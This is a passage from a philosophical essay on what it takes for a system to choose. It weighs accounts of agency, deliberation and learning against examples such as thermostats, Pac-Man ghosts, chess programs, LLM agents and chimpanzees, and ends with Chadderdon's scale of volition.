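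It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 has anything like beliefs. List discusses the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that a model may predict text better if it has states that represent the world accurately, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires considering its internal organisation as well as its behaviour. For Voyager, this would mean finding out whether something inside the model keeps track of the game.

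The makers of a similar system were more cautious than Martela. They used a language model to run 25 characters in a simulated small town, giving each a paragraph describing its identity and a store of its later experiences. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) quotes their comment that the characters' behaviour resembles that of animated Disney characters and does "not imply genuine agency". This disclaimer is not an argument, but it identifies what is at issue. A viewer can predict what a cartoon character will do from its goals because an animator has drawn it to behave that way. Martela has to show that Voyager's apparent goals guide its behaviour from within, as List's condition of causal control requires.

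### Whether the verdict depends on a frame

Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, including which goals and devices the observer considers. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first adopting a frame, a set of commitments that they consider arbitrary. They base the argument on Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, which they divide into four.

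First, an observer must draw a boundary around the system. If a person is holding a stick, the boundary can include or exclude the stick, and a thermostat also allows several boundaries. Second, the system must be the source of its own action. Whether it is depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.

The third condition is that the system have a goal. If any goal counts, a broken thermostat that always sends the same setting of 20 degrees can have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues cite a mathematical result that shows the same problem. If every outcome is worth zero to a system, no action is better than any other, so whatever it does is consistent with pursuing that worthless goal as well as possible. An observer therefore needs a further principle to decide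 which goals are meaningful.

The fourth is adaptivity, meaning that the system's inputs affect its outputs in the right way. A system that follows a fixed rule linking each situation to an action is adaptive if any change of output counts, because its action varies with the situation, but not if only a change in the rule counts. This is close to the difference between context-sensitive behaviour and the simple definition, although Abel and colleagues want both standards to be available as frames.

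The argument about goals is weaker than it seems, because a goal that is consistent with every behaviour doesn't predict any particular one. If every outcome were worth zero to the triangle, it would pick each of the four moves with probability 1/4, and its ten steps to the right would have a probability of about one in a million. With the magenta balloon as the goal, the same steps had a probability of 1/11. Comparing predictions is therefore enough to reject the goal that values every outcome at zero, without separately judging which goals are meaningful.

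This reply still leaves some arbitrary elements. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer has already identified the system, its inputs and its outputs. They also chose the four balloons as goals, and a longer list could have changed the verdict on the triangle that turned at walls.

An answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. An object's speed depends on a frame, but there is still a fact about how fast a train is moving relative to the ground. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and say it remains unclear how to choose between frames, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. List could accept this and still maintain that some frames miss a capacity that a system really has. In practice, the claim "this thermostat chooses" is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as part of the thermostat and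 which rival explanation the claim is meant to improve on.

### Changing what actions do

Two explanations can predict the same behaviour in ordinary conditions but different behaviour when conditions change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such changes in its proposed definition of an agent as a system that would adopt a different rule for acting if its actions affected the world differently.

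Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it were trying to stop the water, so a comparison of descriptions might class it as an agent. But the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas a profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues add that comparing descriptions by length works badly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because a direct description is already so short that referring to a goal cannot shorten it.

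Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. The mouse's chance of finding the cheese is therefore

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

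if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. An experimenter then reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Choosing left now gives the mouse a 0.70 chance. If it finds out about the change and starts choosing left, its rule for acting depends on what its actions achieve. The experimenter could also leave the cheese alone and change the ice, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Left would again be the better choice.

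A further experiment can identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice. If it does stop adjusting, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a general procedure and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents always respond optimally to the changes, which real mice presumably do not.

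The same kind of experiment decides between the two explanations of the thermostat. If somebody altered the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room even colder, because its negative feedback depends on the heater producing heat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent. They add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

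They say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different system if actions had had different effects. The finished system generally isn't one, because it doesn't change after training. On this view, the Go network is not an agent, because it would still play for more territory if the rules changed so that the player with less won.

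Grunt fails as well. If the game's health packs began to injure players, Grunt's rules would still send it to collect them. Voyager might pass the test for some changes, although GPT-4's parameters stay fixed while it plays. If a familiar action stopped working, the error would go into the next prompt, and the model could write different code. This ability to adjust is a better reason for separating Voyager from a scripted bot than the difficulty of reading GPT-4's parameters, which concerns the limits of observers' understanding rather than Voyager's abilities.

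The procedure's result still depends on the frame. Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues' own statement that finding an agent depends on the variables in the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the mouse counts as an agent when the model has separate variables for how the ice and the cheese behave, but not when the model omits those variables, even though the two models are essentially the same. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

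The experimenter also has to decide whether to count a thermostat's designers as part of the system. Someone who asks whether a thermostat chooses usually means the device on the wall, which does not choose on Kenton and colleagues' account. The designers' ability to respond to an altered heater shows only that the designers choose.

A system can pass only if it can find out that its actions now have different effects. People can be told this, but the mouse has to discover it over repeated trials. An animal whose habits were all fixed at birth would fail, even if those habits served it well in normal conditions.

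## Learning, deliberation and the limits of behavioural evidence

A mouse that starts going left after an experimenter moves the cheese has changed internally, whereas a thermostat does not change when its heater starts cooling the room, however cold the room gets. Choice may therefore require a certain kind of internal process. The obvious candidates are learning, which changes how a system will respond in future, and deliberation, in which the system evaluates possible actions before acting.

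The philosopher Margaret Boden held that autonomy is not all-or-none. On her account, a system has more of it to the extent that:

- inner mechanisms, which depend partly on the system's history, come between its surroundings and its response;
- the system generated those mechanisms itself, instead of having them imposed from outside;
- it can reflect on the mechanisms or selectively modify them.

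A thermostat with hysteresis has a little inner mediation, since its response at 20°C depends on a stored bit. But engineers fixed the rule for using that bit, and the thermostat cannot change the rule. A smoker who notices her habit, dislikes it and trains herself out of it scores well on all three counts.

### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for the beginnings of agency in how a system transforms its input. They sort systems into three classes and propose that only members of the highest class can be agents, though membership does not guarantee agency. In their equations, *I* is the input, *R* is the response and ε is random error.

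A Class I system reacts without memory:

*R*(*t*) = α(*t*)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*)

It multiplies the input by α, which may drift over time but never depends on the input. Someone who knew α could therefore work out the input from the response, to within the error. Ordinary electrical resistors work this way, and according to Kagan and colleagues, simple reflexes do too.

A Class II system applies a fixed transformation *T*:

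*R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*)

Nobody can recover the input from the response, because *T* discards information. *T* may also use an internal state that holds a memory of past inputs. The main example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received.

In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes as a result of what the system does:

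*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + εₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

Here *G* is the rule that produces the next transformation from the present transformation and response. Networks of living neurons are one example of a system that changes in this way. Kagan and colleagues call this property adaptivity and distinguish it from learning in the narrower sense, in which a system changes to better meet a goal or gain more reward.

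They simulated one system from each class and plotted its response to an input that rose and fell smoothly. The Class I system produced fixed lines. The Class II system, a memristor, traced the same loop repeatedly because its response to a given voltage depended on the voltages before it. The Class III system was a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusted its sensitivity, and its loop drifted across the plot.

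### Why two thermostats are in different classes

Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II. They do not explain the difference, and engineers commonly use both names for a controller that is either fully on or fully off.

Hysteresis would explain the difference between the on/off thermostat and the bang-bang thermostat. Kagan and colleagues treat a hysteresis loop as a sign of memory, which Class I systems lack. If their on/off thermostat has one threshold and their bang-bang thermostat has two, only the bang-bang thermostat needs to store whether the heating is on.

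However, the equations do not support this explanation. A thermostat with one threshold gives the same response, heating, at 12°C and at 18°C, so nobody could work out the temperature from the response. This loss of information defines Class II, and Kagan and colleagues include thresholds among the Class II operations. Yet they also write that a thermostat belongs in Class I even if it adjusts its threshold. The thermostat in their simulation does not support the explanation either, because a regular timing signal switches it between two settings regardless of its input. The single-threshold thermostat loses information but has no memory, so the two properties are different.

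Neither thermostat meets Class III, because that class requires a change in the rule that connects the state and the surroundings to the behaviour. A stored bit is enough for the simple definition.

### A controller that tunes itself

Engineers can build that ability cheaply. Take the heat-seeking missile that turns through *k* times its error at each step. With *k* fixed at 2.5, its error grew from 8 degrees to 27. Now suppose the missile halves *k* whenever it overshoots the target:

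| Step | *k* used | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 8° |
| 1 | 2.5 | −12° |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3° |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.1° |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.4° |

The missile now corrects its own method of correcting errors, as Class III requires. This takes one more stored number and one more instruction.

One could also describe the missile as a Class II system. The instruction "halve *k* after an overshoot" never changes, so if *k* is part of the internal state, the missile follows a fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues call the transformation in a Class III system a "state variable". They reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame, because it would make agency a feature of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But their top two classes seem to need such a frame. They could reply that the rule consists of whatever changes slowly, and in their simulation the sensitivity did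 change much more slowly than the resistance. But then the difference between the classes would be a matter of degree, because slowness is.

*Explaining Volition Without Resorting to Free Will*, an online essay, treats choosing as just going from information to action, so a computer makes choices when it assigns tasks to its processors. The essay argues that people own their choices in a way the computer does not, because they modify the process that produces them, and after enough modifications most of that process is their own work. A commenter asked whether a controller that tuned itself until it could balance an upside-down pendulum would then have volition. The author replied that it would own its choices more than a controller tuned by an engineer, but less than a person, who can also change how she learns.

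The missile suggests that this kind of ownership is weak. If *k* starts anywhere above 1, repeated halving leaves it between 0.5 and 1, so the maker's original setting soon has little influence. The new setting depends instead on the maker's halving rule and the way the missile responds to its controls, neither of which comes from the controller. This limitation is not unique to machines, since people also learn by means they inherited, from experiences they mostly did not choose. Even so, self-modification can free a system from its first settings without making the new ones its own in any stronger sense.

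### Reflexes and habits

An innate response also tests the condition. People blink when something flies towards their eye, without having to learn to. Because the blink is a simple reflex, Kagan and colleagues would put it in Class I, and hardly anybody would call it a choice.

But the classification depends on the most advanced process a system contains, so a person is a Class III system both when blinking and when winking at a friend. Because it classifies the person and not the action, it cannot distinguish the blink from the wink, though people usually use the word "voluntary" to make that distinction.

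Requiring that learning shaped the particular act would give odd results. An experienced driver who brakes without thinking would meet the requirement, having learned to do so, but someone who solves an unfamiliar puzzle at the first attempt would not, even though the puzzle-solver seems to be choosing at least as much as the driver. Learning can also make an act less deliberate. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), McCarthy points out that people often practise in order to replace the comparison of consequences with an automatic reaction.

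### Options and their consequences

McCarthy, the computer scientist who once ascribed beliefs to thermostats, did not ascribe free will to them. He thought that a system has the simplest kind of free will if it represents its possible actions, works out their consequences and performs the action whose consequences it prefers. Let Result(*a*, *s*) be the situation that the system expects if it performs action *a* in situation *s*. With two possible actions, its choice is

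- *a*₁, if it prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*);
- *a*₂, otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million, so he performs the first. The theory of consequences covers both actions but leaves open which one John will perform. His preference then determines his choice, and this process may be deterministic. The alternatives exist in the theory John uses to decide, and McCarthy thinks they need not exist anywhere else.

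In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) also gave an external sense of "can", which ignores how a system decides. In this sense, a system can bring about anything that could happen if its output signals were replaced with others. A thermostat in a freezing room can therefore leave the heating off, although it won't. Almost everything with an output has alternatives of this kind, but an ordinary thermostat has no representation of them.

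Chess programs represent their alternatives, because they list the legal moves before scoring them. McCarthy therefore credits them with a minimal kind of free will, cars with none and people with a lot. List excludes a simple chess computer because it can be described as following a fixed rule from each position to the next. That description is irrelevant for McCarthy, whose criterion is how the program gets from one position to the next.

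### Ghosts that compare exits

McCarthy suspected that frogs don't meet his condition. He doubted that a frog that sees two flies compares the consequences of catching each before it shoots its tongue at one. He thought that almost no animals made such comparisons, though he had heard of experiments suggesting that apes sometimes do.

The ghosts in Pac-Man meet McCarthy's condition, however. At an intersection, the program compares the exits Blinky could take. The exits are the actions, the tiles beyond them are the results, and the program prefers tiles closer to the target. It looks only one tile ahead, but McCarthy says the simplest form of free will doesn't require looking further. The Quake III bot Grunt retreats by an if-then rule, without comparing any options. On McCarthy's account, a system that reacts by such rules has no free will.

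A thermostat could qualify with a small change. Suppose it predicts that the room will be at 21.5°C in an hour with the heating on and 17°C with it off. If the target is 20°C, these predictions are off by 1.5 and 3 degrees, so it switches the heating on. This thermostat has two options, predicts the result of each and ranks the results by how close they are to the target. McCarthy suggests that greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can be, and McCarthy would have little reason to deny that this thermostat has free will too.

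### Deliberation with a model of the world

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) sets a somewhat higher standard. An agent must be able to build a model of the world that includes its own place in it, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

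They give the example of deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Suppose that exercise is worth 5, getting wet is worth −10 and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is then worth 5 if it stays dry and −5 if it rains, so its expected utility is

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3.

The agent takes the bus if the bus scores higher than that. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom calculate like this, but think the formula captures the approximate form of many decisions. To deliberate, the agent copies its model once for each option and imagines itself acting in each copy. Their paper is about physics, and the copying matters most to its argument because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

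Ordinary thermostats fail because they act directly on the temperature. Artificial intelligence textbooks call a thermostat a "simple reflex agent", which Adlam and colleagues regard as a broader and looser use of "agent". Pac-Man's ghosts probably fail too, since measuring the distance from a tile to a target hardly amounts to modelling a world.

A chess program passes, at least within the game. It stores the position and which side it is playing, tries out moves on copies of the position and makes the best one it finds. Its options are all chess moves, so it does not respond to a fire in the room or evaluate whether to stop playing. Adlam and colleagues set learning aside, so the program passes whether or not it improves. Kagan and colleagues do take learning into account, and would apparently put a chess program with a fixed scoring formula in Class II and deny that it is an agent.

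A patient who can no longer form lasting memories can still decide between soup and a sandwich, which suggests that a system can choose without learning. Kagan and colleagues could answer that her brain still adapts from one moment to the next. Even so, her order looks like a choice because she compared the dishes, and a chess program also compares options.

### Weighing what matters

The thermostat that predicts temperatures and the chess program both evaluate options by a standard without evaluating the standard itself. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), Dias Ferreira argues that an agent must also judge what matters in its present situation, and why, in light of its commitments. He calls this affective-conative inference and lists it as one of five elements of agency, along with perception, intent, constraint and feedback. On his account, a system that entirely lacks any of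 the five is not an agent.

His example is a personal assistant program that detects three things at once: a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The warning should come first. But if the messages said one of the children was on the way to hospital, they should take priority, and the warning could wait or go to a colleague. An assistant that interrupted its user in the wrong order would have failed to judge significance, even if it had perceived and reasoned perfectly well.

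Dias Ferreira credits Rosenblueth and colleagues with showing how feedback can steer a system towards a target, but adds that feedback does not explain how one of several possible targets becomes significant. A thermostat, even one that makes predictions, has only one target and so has no alternatives to weigh. Blinky, one of the ghosts in Pac-Man, alternates between chasing the player and going to his corner, but he switches on a timetable and does not weigh the two.

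Grunt is harder to classify. Its rules put survival ahead of fighting when it is badly hurt, so it has more than one aim and a way of ranking them. Dias Ferreira requires each element to be present only "in part", so Grunt might qualify. But he also writes that a commitment does not turn into behaviour simply because a trigger fires, and Grunt's retreat looks very much like a response to a trigger. He understandably leaves this boundary vague, since he reports no experiments and offers the theory mainly as a guide for designing assistants.

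One reason to make appraisal a condition on volition is that it would explain why a chess program seems to choose its moves but not to choose to play. However, this condition may demand too much of a single act. A person can pick one of two identical tins from a shelf without weighing anything of importance.

### A table that plays noughts and crosses

Learning shows in behaviour, because a system that has learned responds differently to the same input. Kagan and colleagues distrust behaviour as a guide to agency, yet they detected adaptivity by comparing inputs with outputs. They fitted a straight line to four seconds of data at a time and tracked its slope. The slope settled at a constant value for the ordinary memristor but rose for the adaptive one as the input sped up.

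Deliberation is harder to observe, since it happens before the system acts. McCarthy illustrates this with noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe. The usual program considers its possible moves. But each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so the board has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, and a programmer could store the best move for each in a table. A program that consulted the table would play exactly as the usual one does, but it would consider no alternatives, and McCarthy denies that it would have free will. Ken Thompson built such tables for chess endings with up to five pieces on the board.

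In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold any conversation because its makers had stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say. It would pass Turing's test by looking up answers, so Block concluded that intelligence must depend on more than behaviour. A similar machine could store a suitable action for every situation and seem to deliberate about each one.

Chadderdon's test for deliberation is whether a system can do a task, such as playing a game or finding its way, that requires it to evaluate several possibilities without acting on them. The table shows that an observer cannot always tell what a task requires, since noughts and crosses seems to need such evaluation but does not. Chadderdon applies the test to chimpanzees using indirect signs. Wolfgang Köhler saw his chimpanzees pause before they piled up boxes to reach fruit. Chadderdon writes only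 that the pause "suggests" deliberation, and an animal can also pause because it is confused or tired. In 1970 another chimpanzee, Julia, faced a series of locked boxes, each containing the key to the next, with food in the last. She chose the correct starting key on her first attempt.

### An experiment with baffles

McCarthy proposed an experiment that would make a lookup table a less plausible explanation of an ape's choices. The ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles as it falls and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which gives 64 combinations, and the ape can see how the baffles are set. It practises on 32 of the combinations. If it then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that it can predict the bounces.

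Luck would be a poor explanation, because an ape that guessed would get all 32 right about once in four billion attempts. So would a memorised list, which would not contain the new combinations. But the ape might have found a short cut that did not require imagining any bounces. If each baffle set one way reversed the side on which the prize came out, the ape could succeed every time by noticing whether the number of such baffles was odd or even.

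McCarthy describes the brain activity that would change his mind about frogs. Suppose one area of a frog's brain responds when the frog tastes a fly, and responds in the same way but more weakly when the frog only sees the fly. If a frog that saw two flies activated this area for each in turn, then chose consistently according to their taste, McCarthy would accept that it was comparing consequences.

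### The case for inferring from behaviour

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend inferring hidden mental processes from behaviour. They write about consciousness in machines but apply the same reasoning to any hidden mental process. Scientists discovered such processes in humans by looking for the best explanation of what people do, since nobody can read the brain's computations directly. Palminteri and Wu think it would be unreasonable to demand more evidence than this for machines whose workings are equally opaque.

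One reply to Block is that science deals with what is physically possible. A machine that stored a reply to everything would need an impossibly large memory and would take far too long to search it, so a scientist who gets prompt, sensible answers to almost any question can rule it out. Adlam and colleagues make a similar point about action. A lookup table for getting to campus would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals, whereas a system that represents how rain affects walking can handle combinations it has never encountered. They also cite mathematical results by Richens and others, according to which any system that can pursue distant goals in complex surroundings must have an accurate predictive model of those surroundings.

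This argument answers the objection from Block's machine but not the one from the noughts-and-crosses table, which is small, fast and easy to build. It also doesn't establish that a system deliberates. The Go network that plays without searching ahead may well contain a rich model of the game, but it still produces its move without comparing the consequences of different moves.

Palminteri and Wu describe the inference with Bayes' rule. Suppose an animal has a 0.8 probability of solving a new puzzle at the first attempt if it deliberates, and a 0.1 probability if it does not. An observer who initially gave the animal a 50 per cent chance of being able to deliberate should be 89 per cent confident after seeing it succeed. If the observer had given an unfamiliar machine a 1 per cent chance, the same success would raise that to only about 7 per cent. Palminteri and Wu therefore require much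 more behavioural evidence from machines than from apes.

The two programs that play noughts and crosses make identical moves, so the moves are equally probable whether or not the program deliberates. Under the rule, the observer's confidence therefore stays the same however many games she watches. Response times might help, since a program that searches should take longer when it has more moves to consider, but a programmer could build the same delays into the table.

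Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly replied to an earlier version of Palminteri and Wu's argument in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*. They point out that for any property that depends on an inner process, somebody could in principle construct a lookup table that produces the behaviour without the process. They conclude that behaviour is never sufficient evidence of such a property, even if the inference is called Bayesian. They want researchers to propose theories of the process and test for it directly. They also cite a proof that the number of observations needed to identify what a system does grows exponentially with the complexity of its behaviour. McCarthy's ape illustrates this growth, since 20 baffles would have more than a million combinations.

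Some of the disagreement is about the word "sufficient". Vorobeva and colleagues are right that behaviour cannot guarantee an inner process, and Palminteri and Wu claim only that it can make one probable. They also agree that looking inside a system is a good method if researchers have a definite theory of the process and can read the system's workings, and they give the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. McCarthy's account of deliberation is a definite theory, and anyone with the right expertise can read the program of a thermostat, a ghost or a chess computer, so there is no need to guess from these machines' behaviour. Behaviour remains a large part of the evidence for apes and large neural networks.

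### The objection that volition requires consciousness

Someone could accept all of this and still insist that a voluntary act must be consciously willed. A chess program compares its moves but, as far as anyone knows, experiences nothing. On this view it has no will, and neither does any other system that lacks awareness, which Chadderdon calls a "zombie".

Chadderdon largely concedes the point for simple systems and routine acts. He writes that well-learned, automatic responses need only "zombie" processing, while consciousness becomes important when something goes wrong or the situation is new. He suggests that consciousness may also train future behaviour, as when pride or guilt about an act makes a person more or less likely to repeat it. He expects that a machine able to deliberate would probably be about as conscious as a non-primate mammal.

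If McCarthy's kind of deliberation is enough, chess programs cast doubt on Chadderdon's expectation, since few people believe that a program that lists and scores moves is as conscious as a dog. Chadderdon could reply that he means a richer capacity, which works in unfamiliar situations and draws on memory. But then his prediction is about that richer capacity, and a system can compare options without being conscious.

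McCarthy distinguishes having choices from being conscious of them. A chess program scores its moves one at a time, whereas a human player considers the whole set and may call a position "cramped" because it leaves few good moves. People can also report "I can, but I won't". McCarthy thinks that robots will need this kind of self-knowledge, that engineers can build it, and that it accounts for the human sensation of free will. So an objector who requires only that a chooser know its options is asking for more structure, which a machine could have.

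Patients with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual part of the brain, can respond to things they are not aware of seeing, and some report no sense of having acted on their own account. Kagan and colleagues attribute these responses to fixed processing, which puts them in Class II. Because the patients lack both awareness and flexible control, blindsight does not show which of the two a voluntary act needs.

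The stronger objection is that choice requires experience, even in a system that weighs its options, knows what they are and learns from the results. If experience changes how such a system controls its actions, it should make some difference to the system's behaviour or inner workings, and researchers could look for that difference. If experience has no effect on control, it is hard to see why the power to choose and control one's actions should depend on it, though it might still matter a great deal to whether anyone is responsible for the choice or can be harmed by it.

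## A scale of volition from rocks to literate humans

Requiring goals, learning or deliberation would rule out some of the systems that satisfy the simple definition, but each requirement would rule out a different set. Chadderdon put these and several other abilities in an ordered list and proposed that a system has more volition the further it gets through the list, rather than making any one of the three the condition for volition.

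His scale has four levels, numbered 0 to 3, which he divides into thirteen sublevels. Each sublevel after 0.0 adds a feature and has a question that tests for it.

| Sublevel | Name | Feature added | Test question | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Inanimate objects | None | None | Rocks, cups |
| 0.1 | Schizoid automata | Activity of its own | Does it act without obvious prompting from outside? | Clocks, wind-up dolls |
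| 0.2 | Reactive automata | Response to surroundings | Do its surroundings alter that activity? | Running engines |
| 1.0 | Value-driven automata | A goal | Does it seem to be trying to approach or avoid something? | Thermostats, heat-seeking missiles |
| 1.1 | Modal value-driven automata | Changing goals | Does it have different goals in different conditions? | Single-celled organisms, insects, Pac-Man ghosts |
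| 2.0 | Pavlovian organisms | Learning | Does it develop new and useful ways of approaching or avoiding things? | Simple animals that learn preferences |
| 2.1 | Ideational organisms | Working memory | Can it do a task that needs working memory? | Animals that can keep a cue in mind |
| 2.2 | Recollective organisms | Long-term memory | Can it do a task that needs long-term memory? | Animals that remember facts or events |
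| 2.3 | Deliberative organisms | Comparing possible actions | Can it do something that requires evaluating several possibilities without acting? | Animals that navigate complex spaces |
| 3.0 | Social organisms | Social signals | Does it send social cues and respond selectively to them? | Rats, dogs, horses |
| 3.1 | Manipulative organisms | Handling objects | Can it pick things up and move them? | Monkeys, apes |
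| 3.2 | Symbolic organisms | Language | Does it communicate in a language with syntax and meaning? | Humans before writing |
| 3.3 | Cultural organisms | Stored symbols | Does it store knowledge outside itself in symbols? | Modern humans |

To rate a system, a researcher answers the question for each sublevel, starting at 0.0 and working upwards until an answer is No. The system's rating is the last sublevel where the answer was Yes.

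On Chadderdon's scale, volition begins at 1.0. Clocks and running engines fall below that and have only "proto-volition", because they act but have no goals. At Level 1, evolution or a designer has fixed all of a system's responses. Level 2 organisms learn and remember, but rely mainly on their own brains. Level 3 organisms also use things outside themselves, such as companions, tools and writing.

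Level 2 is ordered this way because deliberation draws on both kinds of memory. Chadderdon imagines a hungry rat that recalls where it once found food. The rat holds that place in working memory, recalls which places lead directly to it, and picks the best of these according to the feelings it associates with them. It then repeats this with the place it picked, until it has worked back to where it is standing. While the rat does this, something in its brain has to disconnect thought from movement, because otherwise imagining a leap might make it leap.

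The top of the scale is harder to justify. Chadderdon counts an expanding "sphere of influence" as part of an increase in volition. An ant affects a small area for a short time, whereas a modern person can affect things across the world for decades. But although a president's choices affect far more people than a shopkeeper's, the president is not obviously better at choosing and controlling her own actions. The scale also ranks people who write above people who only speak. Writing does help people plan, but much of what it does is extend their influence.

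### Dennett's four kinds of creature

Chadderdon compares his scale with Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test", which sorts creatures by how they try out behaviour. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, summarises its four storeys:

- Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection.
- Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives.
- Popperian creatures can test an action internally and discard it if it looks bad.
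- Gregorian creatures use social tools, especially language.

Chadderdon matches Darwinian creatures to Level 1, Skinnerian creatures to Level 2.0, Popperian creatures to Level 2.3 and Gregorian creatures roughly to Level 3. His main additions are the non-volitional systems at the bottom and the two kinds of memory between learning and deliberation.

The roboticist Alan Winfield (2007) explains in *Walterian creatures* that the creatures on each storey of the tower are a subset of those on the storey below, so all Skinnerian creatures are Darwinian but not the reverse. Replying to a critic, Dennett (2019) conceded that he had skimped on how evolution could have produced Popperian creatures from Skinnerian ones, and Gregorian from Popperian. Chadderdon's two kinds of memory suggest what the step to Popperian creatures might have needed, but not how it happened.

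### Rating a thermostat, a ghost and a chimpanzee

Chadderdon places the thermostat at 1.0, the lowest sublevel that counts as volition, without applying the scale's questions to it one by one. The thermostat passes 0.1 if switching a heater counts as acting on its own. Its switching depends on the temperature (0.2), and it brings the room closer to a target (1.0). It fails 1.1 because it has only one target.

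Small improvements would raise its rating. A thermostat set to 20°C by day and 16°C by night has different goals in different conditions, which puts it at 1.1 with the insects. If it also learned when the household got up and started heating in time, it would arguably pass 2.0 as well, crossing what Chadderdon calls the "Great Divide of volition" between systems that learn and systems that do not.

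In *Supplementary Material for Assessing Machine Volition*, Chadderdon rates the ghosts in Pac-Man step by step. The ghosts visibly move about the screen (0.1). They follow Pac-Man as the player moves him (0.2), so they also approach something (1.0). Chadderdon gives them a Yes for 1.1 because he thinks they flee after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. They actually wander then, but their regular trips to the corners of the maze justify the same answer. They never develop new behaviour, so they fail 2.0 and end up at 1.1.

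The chimpanzee gets much further:

| Sublevel | Chadderdon's evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Any visitor to a zoo can see chimpanzees acting on their own | Yes |
| 0.2 | Their play in an enclosure responds to what happens around them | Yes |
| 1.0 | They approach food and one another, and sometimes avoid one another | Yes |
| 1.1 | They forage, mate or fight according to their condition and surroundings | Yes |
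| 2.0 | Köhler's chimpanzees learned to pile up boxes to reach fruit | Yes |
| 2.1 | They are almost perfect at picking out a picture that matches one they saw earlier | Yes |
| 2.2 | Those in the forests of Bossou remember where fig trees are, when the figs ripen and how to climb to them | Yes |
| 2.3 | Köhler's chimpanzees paused before stacking the boxes, and Julia chose the right key at her first attempt | Yes |
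| 3.0 | They obviously exchange social cues | Yes |
| 3.1 | They use sticks to forage for termites | Yes |
| 3.2 | Trained apes such as Kanzi can use simple symbol structures, but wild chimpanzees apparently have no syntax | No |

The chimpanzee is therefore at 3.1. Any observer can see the evidence for the lower sublevels, but the evidence from 2.2 upwards needs more interpretation. Chadderdon admits that behaviour alone may not distinguish long-term memory from conditioning. He finds the evidence from scrub-jays fairly convincing, because they remember where they hid food and don't go back for perishable food after a long time. To detect deliberation, he suggests looking for brain activity that alternates several times between recalling and evaluating before the animal acts.

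Köhler's box-stacking experiment appears twice in the table, as evidence of learning and of deliberation. If the chimpanzees worked out the solution during the pause, the first successful pile shows little about learning by trial and error. Chimpanzees certainly learn, so the rating for learning is still correct, but the example cannot fully support both answers.

The final No is also debatable, because Chadderdon defines volition as a capacity, and so what an ape can do after training arguably matters more than what it does in the wild. He allows that training might bring chimpanzees to 3.2.

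### Whether each level contains the ones below

The rule works well only if a system that fails one question also fails all the later ones. Twelve questions allow 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of answers. If each sublevel contained all those below it, only the thirteen combinations in which every Yes comes before every No would occur. In the other 4,083, the rule leaves out at least one Yes.

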